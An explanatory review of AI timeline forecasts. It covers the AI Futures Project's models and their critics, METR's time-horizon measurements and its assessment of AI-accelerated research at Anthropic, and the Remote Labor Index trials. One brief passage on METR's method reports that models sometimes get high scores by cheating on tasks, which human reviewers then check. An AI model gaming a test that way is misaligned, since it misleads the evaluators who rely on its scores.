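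They published their first model alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that could do as much as a leading company's programmers if there were 30 copies of each, all as good as the company's best programmer and working 30 times as fast. The simpler of the model's two methods projected the growth of AI's time horizon at 80% success until it reached the length a superhuman coder would need. Lifland put this length at ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic put it at a month and a half.

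In June 2025 titotal, who is a computational physicist, published a long critique of the model. Much of it concerned the shape of the curve. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40% to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, the time horizon after *t* months is

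H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H₀ is the time horizon at the start. With T at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The expression in the first brackets falls to zero after T/α, or 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite. This deadline doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start or on how capable it has to become. As titotal pointed out, AI could start with a time horizon of a nanosecond and need one of a trillion years, and the curve would still put superhuman coders before 2030. The forecasters had also treated the 10% as certain, although few inputs affected the result more.

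To show how little the data constrained forecasts, titotal fitted METR's measurements with this type of curve and with a different accelerating curve that had the same number of adjustable values. Both fitted the data closely, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a few months.

The forecasters preferred their second method, which started from a curve fitted to scores on a test of AI research engineering. The method estimated when AI would match the best human on the test and then added time for abilities the test left out. But titotal found that the simulations used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fitted curve. Lifland replied that the curve had informed those estimates, but they differed a lot from it.

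The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes, and its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admits to "a few outright errors". After the forecasters fixed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, using the first method and Lifland's inputs. They rejected most of the other criticisms. They argued that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that intuition combined with a model is better. They compared their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict how a war would go but leave the players less surprised if one starts.

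This is a reasonable defence of modelling in general, but the year 2027 did not come from the model. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they began writing the scenario in early 2024. Kokotajlo felt that AI was already very good at most things apart from long tasks. The forecasters built the timelines model later, mainly to explain their reasoning, and moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. Readers who thought the year came from the simulations were therefore mistaken, as titotal feared. But errors in a model built to explain a date don't show that the date is wrong.

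### The AI Futures Model, step by step

The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025. It has three stages.

The first ends with an "automated coder", an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. The forecasters also describe this milestone as the point when the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One reader objected that no company will ever face that choice, so it is hard to tell when AI has reached the milestone. The forecasters accepted this but said the alternatives they had considered seemed worse.

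To date the automated coder, the forecasters extend the trend in AI's time horizon to the length they think such a coder needs. They adjust the trend in three ways. Money, chips and research staff probably can't keep growing as fast as they have, which makes the date later. AI helps researchers build better AI, which makes it earlier. The forecasters also think each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length should, in some sense, have an infinite time horizon.

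In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the forecasters' term for judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. An automated coder can set up experiments very quickly, but the company has a limited number of chips to run them on, so progress depends increasingly on choosing the right experiments. This stage ends with the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), an AI that matches the research taste of the best human researcher and makes the company's human researchers unnecessary.

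The third stage is feedback, in which automated researchers build better automated researchers. Its speed depends mainly on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the first five take about 17 months. If each later doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long, the first five take about 45 months.

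The factor of 0.7 comes from the *AI 2027* model. In the new model's median case, the factor is 1.2 if only research taste improves. It is below 1 in 38% of the simulations, and in those progress keeps accelerating. The supply of chips also grows during this stage, so progress is faster than these figures imply.

The forecasters run the model many times, drawing each input at random from a range they have chosen. They count how many runs reach a milestone by a given year. The ranges come from very different kinds of evidence.

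| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| AI's current time horizon | Measurement by METR |
| How quickly the time horizon doubles | Measurement, but forecasters decide how much weight to give recent, faster growth |
| Growth in computing power and research staff | Records of past growth, and judgement about future growth |
| Time horizon needed to automate coding | Judgement |
| Whether each doubling takes less time than the last | Judgement |
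| How quickly AI's research taste improves | Judgement, based on how quickly AI has gone from weak to strong human performance at other skills |

Lifland showed how much these choices matter when a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked why his spring 2026 dates were later than Kokotajlo's. With Kokotajlo's inputs, the model predicted the automated coder in June 2028. Changing the time horizon's doubling time from Kokotajlo's 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved the date to October 2028.

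The forecasters disagreed far more about the time horizon that an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo estimated one year and Lifland estimated 125 years. Lifland wanted higher reliability, and he counted more working time for projects that many people do in parallel. Changing this input as well moved the date from October 2028 to December 2029, almost exactly Lifland's date.

A 125-fold disagreement moves the date by only 14 months because the model assumes that growth will accelerate, which is itself a guess. Going from one year to 125 requires about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant 4.5 months each. In the model the doublings get faster, so they take less than half as long.

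In December 2025 Kokotajlo had tested this second guess. When he assumed steady exponential growth and kept his other inputs the same, his forecast for full automation of coding moved five years later, to 2034. When he also assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling about every four months, as it had recently, the date was 2030. So the shape of the curve, which titotal had criticised in the earlier model, was still one of the most important assumptions.

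The time from an automated coder to superintelligence also depends largely on an input the forecasters set by judgment, the speed at which AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo rates it at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's lengthens this period from 1 year to 1.75 years.

The published dates also include adjustments made outside the model. In December 2025 the model gave late 2030 for Lifland's inputs, but he moved his forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo intuitively favoured an earlier date than the model gave, but he kept its median and widened the range on both sides, with a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050.

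### A year of revisions

| Date of update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2025 | Automated coder in late 2029 | Automated coder in 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 | Automated coder in mid-2030 |
| 16 August 2026 | SAR at the end of 2028 | SAR in about 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 |

The December 2025 model gave much later dates than the *AI 2027* model. With every input at its median value, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Little of this change came from new data. About two of the five years came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The earlier model did not account for software getting harder to improve, and an error in its code exaggerated the effect of AI's help.

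Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again, for several reasons. METR had revised its measurements and tested new models, and the forecasters now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The median dates for TED-AI, which could do all white-collar work, moved about a year and a half earlier.

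In August the forecasters reduced their reliance on time horizons. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, it wasn't clear which time horizon would correspond to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one would. Their new favourite measure was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extend the trend in uplift minus 1:

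u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

where u₀ is the uplift today and *d* is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can do all the coding. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Nobody knows the current uplift very precisely. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in April, but such estimates are unreliable. Kokotajlo took 1.04 as a rough lower bound, based on a METR study. With 1.04 as the starting value and the other inputs unchanged, the same formula gives spring 2030.

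The forecasters also added a method that extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him basically the same date for full automation of coding. He found this reassuring because he had guessed the inputs without first working out the results. But the same person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. In August, their dates moved only slightly earlier.

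The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the rough doubling in the speed of progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

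They then estimated the arrival of SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI increases their productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
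| Use only the AI Futures Model runs that match November's 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think that, if nobody deliberately slows development by much, SAR will probably arrive in 2027 and TED-AI has a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The earliest date in the table is the least convincing. It comes from keeping only the runs that match November's figure, which is a sensible way to update a forecast if the model is basically right. But that figure was very unlikely under the model, which is evidence that the model is wrong, and the remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of the error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date became later.

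The other methods offer little independent confirmation because they mostly rely on Anthropic's figures or on METR's partly redacted report about the company. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

The surprise suggests that the December model was probably too pessimistic about how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. The forecasters had moved their dates later mainly because they expected less of this help, and METR's report suggests that there was much more of it than they had allowed for.

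### Whether the feedback sustains itself

AI could take over AI research soon without setting off an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the two as separate questions. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI does more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

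In a simplified version, software that is 1% better supplies *a*% more research labour, 1% more labour adds *b*% to total effort, and 1% more effort eventually makes the software *c*% better. With a fixed supply of chips, progress keeps accelerating if

a × b × c > 1

For example, if the values are 2, 0.5 and 0.8, the product is 0.8 and the feedback fades. Raising *b* from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the product 1.12, and progress accelerates. The value of *b* is low when researchers have plenty of ideas and code but are waiting for chips to run experiments.

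Davidson thinks METR's report is strong evidence that the first link is more powerful than he had believed, because Anthropic's research labour had grown much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of improvement in AI capabilities. He changed his view of the second link only slightly. Progress sped up even though growth in training compute did not, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps without extra chips. But a shortage of chips could still limit progress to several times today's pace. Some improvements to algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers might not be able to discover them without more computing power.

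Davidson thinks the third link is a bit stronger than he had assumed, because part of the acceleration seems to have come from AI becoming easier to improve. Someone who doubts that AI caused much of the acceleration should raise their estimate of this link's strength by more, since something else must explain the faster progress. Overall, he thinks an intelligence explosion has become more likely but "could still go either way", and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

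The futurist Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He wrote before METR's report, and Davidson's analysis suggests that at least the first link is stronger than the earlier evidence indicated. It is unclear whether it is strong enough to make up such a large shortfall, especially as the report contains little evidence about a future shortage of chips.

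When AI could do any remote job doesn't necessarily depend on whether progress keeps accelerating. As Davidson points out, automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it then stopped accelerating. But the AI Futures Project's dates for TED-AI leave only months between automated research and AI that can do all white-collar work, and such a short gap probably requires strong feedback.

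### From automated AI research to all remote work

The AI Futures Model is mainly a model of AI research. The group describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as "very rough", but its forecasts for TED-AI depend heavily on it. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If TED-AI can't come before SAR, there is a five in seven chance on these estimates that TED-AI arrives before 2028 given that SAR does. If the forecaster lowers the chance of TED-AI to 35%, that probability is still one half.

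The argument for such a short gap, like Patel's, is that automated researchers could find whatever is still missing. Kokotajlo finds it especially plausible that current AI cannot learn on the job, the limitation Patel emphasises, and that it needs far more examples than a person does. He doubts that AI has to overcome either limitation before it can automate AI research, and he expects the automated researchers to solve such problems soon after it does. Mowshowitz likewise thinks that a company with SAR would quickly use it to build TED-AI or something better.

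If this is right, AI that is still poor at most office work could be only months away from doing all of it. Slow progress in accounting or customer support would then be weak evidence about when AI will master them, so the argument is difficult to test before SAR exists.

One reason for doubt is Patel's own point that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies. The author had expected it to be only about four times longer on the easy-to-check tasks. Much of AI research is easy to check, but a manager may never find out whether a different marketing plan would have worked better.

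METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes ordinary jobs hard. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score every task automatically, none involves dealing with other autonomous agents, and few penalise mistakes heavily or require careful use of a limited resource. A remote bookkeeper has to chase colleagues for receipts and may not be able to reverse a wrong payment. Witkin concludes that the tests provide almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because an AI that couldn't complete long software tasks couldn't do many remote jobs either. But the trend is much better evidence about automated coding than about bookkeeping.

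Another problem is that research can't speed up all the feedback an AI needs to learn from. A tax adviser, for example, may find out whether advice to a company was sound only when an inspector examines the accounts three years later. Automated researchers couldn't make the inspection happen sooner, but they could train an AI on records of old inspections, if firms were willing to share them, or find a way for it to learn from very few examples. Either might work, but getting the records could take longer than the research.

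The AI Futures Project's working definition of TED-AI makes this obstacle smaller, because it allows three months of preparation. TED-AI could therefore exist before any company had collected the records and trained an AI for every occupation, as long as it could learn those jobs in three months.

AI could take over some remote jobs, such as staffing a support desk, well before it can automate AI research. The date of SAR is most useful for estimating when AI could do the hardest remote jobs, which determine when it reaches the 99% threshold. Automated researchers would very likely bring that threshold closer. Expecting AI to reach it within months of their arrival means assuming strong feedback, enough chips, and skills that carry over to work that is hard to check, but the model's data are almost entirely about software and AI research.

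## Measured trends in AI capability

Many recent forecasts start from METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the longest 50% horizon among public models at 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. Extending that trend gives early dates, but METR's tests are mostly software tasks, and it is unclear how well the results apply to other remote jobs.

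### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one that involves writing a program to process payments in several currencies and time zones without counting any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and human experts take nearly 24 hours on average to complete the task.

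METR explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It first pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which limits the influence of one very slow person. If three people take 1, 2 and 8 hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 16, or about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary mean is about 3.7 hours.

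METR then runs the model six times on each task, or about 1,000 times in total. Models sometimes get a high score by cheating, so human reviewers check any suspicious runs. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, this is a logistic curve on the logarithm of human time, which can be written as

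P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so it is always shorter.

A model's time horizon can be much shorter when a higher success rate is required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures imply a logistic curve with a slope (β) of about 0.58, which would give a horizon of about 7 minutes at 90% success and 7 seconds at 99%. The last figure shouldn't be taken literally, since METR doesn't have enough very short tasks to measure such high reliability, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

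A time horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a 27-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for 27 hours. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR has in mind something more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

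### From one hour to 27

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR has since measured much longer time horizons.

| Model | Date of measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
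| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Best public result on new, harder tasks | November 2026 | 27 hours |

The time horizon doubled about five times in the 20 months between the first and last rows, or once every four months. This is close to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues found, although the last row comes from a different set of tasks. The latest result, 27 hours, is about three and a half eight-hour days, though Faisal (2026) describes it as about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

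METR needed new tasks because the best models could do most of the old ones. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. When a model fails at very few tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable on the old tasks. The new set includes much longer tasks, but according to Faisal, most of the human completion times for them are estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore depends largely on judgements about how long people would take.

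The estimated speed of the trend also depends on the choice of tasks and years. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks caused this drop by lowering the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

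Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people. This matters for the size of the time horizon but probably much less for its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less certain. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make them 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true value of the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which at the current rate would move a forecast by little more than four months.

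METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people. If METR did, the longest tasks would look too short, and true growth would be faster than METR's estimate.

### Extending the trend

If the time horizon keeps doubling every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a target of T hours is

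d × log₂(T / 27)

Going from 27 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, and reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 6.2. The starting point for the dates below is November 2026.

| Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, the latest estimate | About 9 months, in late summer 2027 | About 22 months, in autumn 2028 |
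| 7 months, the estimate from early 2025 | About 18 months, in mid-2028 | About 43 months, in mid-2030 |

With the older doubling time, the projected date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a working year is almost two years later. That doubling time is an average over a period that began with GPT-2, so using it means assuming that progress will return to a much slower pace.

Both rows assume exponential growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because there has been no sign of a slowdown and tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This also limits the forecast, because measurements made before a slowdown may not show that one is coming.

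It is also unclear what time horizon an AI needs to do a remote job. Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker handles projects that take several weeks, which suggests a horizon of about a working month. Few people have a single task that lasts a year, and someone who answers customers' questions may rarely have one that lasts an hour. Even in software, the field that METR has measured best, the target is a matter of judgement, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give very different estimates for automated coding.

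### From software tasks to any remote job

A forecaster who uses these dates to predict when AI could do any remote job has to assume that software represents other kinds of work, that tasks with checkable answers represent tasks without them, and that an AI that succeeds half the time is useful. Soon after METR published its first results, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that people were treating them as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most remote workers within five years. It argued that the results revealed little about this and, if anything, were evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

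METR has partly checked the assumption about software. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other abilities, including driving and computer use, though much of the data is less reliable. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

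Even a large gap between fields may not delay automation for long. Suppose AI's time horizon in bookkeeping is 100 times shorter than in software, or 6.6 doublings behind. Bookkeeping would reach software's current level in about two years if its time horizon doubled every 3.6 months, but would need more than six years if it doubled once a year. The rate of progress in each field therefore matters more than the current gap, and for a threshold such as 99% of remote jobs, the slowest fields matter most.

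Marcus's more basic objection is that the time people spend on a task is a poor measure of its difficulty for an AI. A person can count the letter r in "strawberry" in a few seconds, but chatbots became notorious for getting it wrong. METR's results partly support him. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If length were all that mattered, it would have had about an even chance on each. Length still predicts success on average, but a company can't safely assume that an AI will manage a particular four-hour task just because it has managed others.

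The people METR timed were also new to each project, like freelancers on their first day. An employee who knows the project could often finish much faster, perhaps in a tenth of the time, according to an estimate Naam cites. In that case, 27 hours on METR's tests would correspond to less than three hours of an experienced employee's work. Making up that tenfold difference would take 3.3 doublings, or another year at the current rate.

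Tasks without a checkable answer are a bigger problem, because AI companies improve their models largely by rewarding success, which is hard to do for work such as choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tests of judgement. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's staff to use, and the staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

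Models are improving at this kind of work. According to Faisal, METR's staff rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier they had rated every model "clearly below the bar". METR has too few such tasks to estimate how fast models are improving. It has also found that AI does worse on messy software tasks than on tidy ones, and that scores are substantially lower when a person judges the work as a whole than when a computer scores it.

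Some of the best evidence about less tidy work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

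Fitting METR's type of curve to the four success rates gives a rough 50% time horizon of just under an hour in March and just over two hours in October, so the horizon doubled about every five months. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month in spring 2029 and a working year in late 2030, about two years later than METR's latest trend suggests. The calculation is crude because it uses only two task lengths. It may also miss some of the progress, since researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

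The results are much worse at 80% success. Naam puts the time horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's internal research tasks and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for tasks that were ambiguous or impossible. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Naam concedes that exponential growth could close even a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. The gap has been growing, however, based on only four months of evidence from one company.

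Whether 50% success is useful depends on how easily someone can spot a failure. A programmer can ask an AI for a piece of software, run the tests, and ask again if they fail. When a job has a series of steps and nobody checks them, errors accumulate. If ten steps must all go right and each has an independent 50% chance, the job succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A drop-in remote worker is supposed to work without close supervision, so it would need either very high reliability or the ability to notice and correct its own mistakes.

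### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's time horizons describe public models, but its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), also covers unreleased ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records, including training data, computing power and test scores, and interviewed the people building the models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

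METR's main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one measure of capability. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have risen on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate.

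METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. METR gave little weight to the staff's estimate of a twelvefold gain in productivity, partly because a company doesn't necessarily progress 12 times as fast when each person works 12 times as fast.

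The acceleration may have other causes. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs seem to account for much of the acceleration. METR acknowledges that it may have underestimated causes other than AI, that the index favours tasks with checkable answers, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But METR could also have underestimated the acceleration, since some growth rates had risen again recently and AI was taking over more of the research.

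Outsiders can't settle the question because of Anthropic's redactions. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although AI companies give it free use of their models. The estimate that progress has doubled is easier to trust than the 80% figure, because METR could publish the results of its test-score analysis but not most of its reasons for crediting AI.

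In August, Anthropic told the public that its models were not yet speeding up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall, so forecasters who relied on it would have expected slower progress than METR found.

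METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

The acceleration could bring the extrapolated dates much closer. Naam describes a rule of thumb that every five points on a similar index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that also holds for the 50% horizon, models that rise 1.9 times as fast on the index double their time horizon 1.9 times as fast, and Greenblatt's doubling time of 135 days for 2025 would shrink to 71 days. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon would reach a working month in about six months and a working year in about 14 months, in early 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters reached similarly early dates for automated AI research after reading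 the assessment.

Public models have not yet shown such a short doubling time, and the rule of thumb may fail for tasks far longer than any METR has tested. METR is even less sure how the acceleration affects broad or poorly defined tasks, which are common in remote jobs outside software.

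## Trials of AI on paid remote work

Several groups have tested AI on a wider range of remote work than METR has, by giving it paid professional tasks and asking people to judge the results. The two best-known tests seem to contradict each other. In December 2025, OpenAI's newest model had a win rate of about 70% against experienced professionals on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agents at the time completed fewer than 5% of projects to a standard a client would accept.

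### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells data and tests to AI developers, launched the Remote Labor Index (RLI) in October 2025 with a paper by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), *Remote Labor Index*. The index's 240 projects come from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers supplied 550 projects, and the testers kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. They excluded physical work, work whose results take a long time to judge (such as raising a website's search ranking), and work that involves dealing directly with the client, such as tutoring.

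Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because some projects are very large.

For each project, three reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and vote on whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a "reasonable client" would accept it. Work that is nearly good enough gets no credit. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

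At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects, or about six. Nearly half of the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Some files were corrupt, and some sets of drawings showed a house whose design changed between views. The successes were mostly in audio, logos, advertisements, report writing and data retrieval.

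| Model | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus, the best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% |

The last four scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Those for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports that the testers changed how they run the models. At launch, each agent had a budget of $30 per project. The testers later raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and gave the models up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. They also added a second AI agent that criticises the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revises it.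 Some of the early rise therefore came from a better set-up. But a company replacing a freelancer would also use a good set-up, so the later scores are probably the fairer measure of ability.

Two of the projects show how AI can come close and still fail. In one, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. In the other, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. Its picture looked good because it came from an image generator, but the 3D model was misshapen and had no textures.

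A reviewer can catch this only by opening the 3D file and looking at it, which AI judges often fail to do. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, GPT-5.5 scored 17.9% instead of 6.3%. This failure matters for remote work as well as for testing, because an employee who can't tell whether their own work is finished needs someone else to check it.

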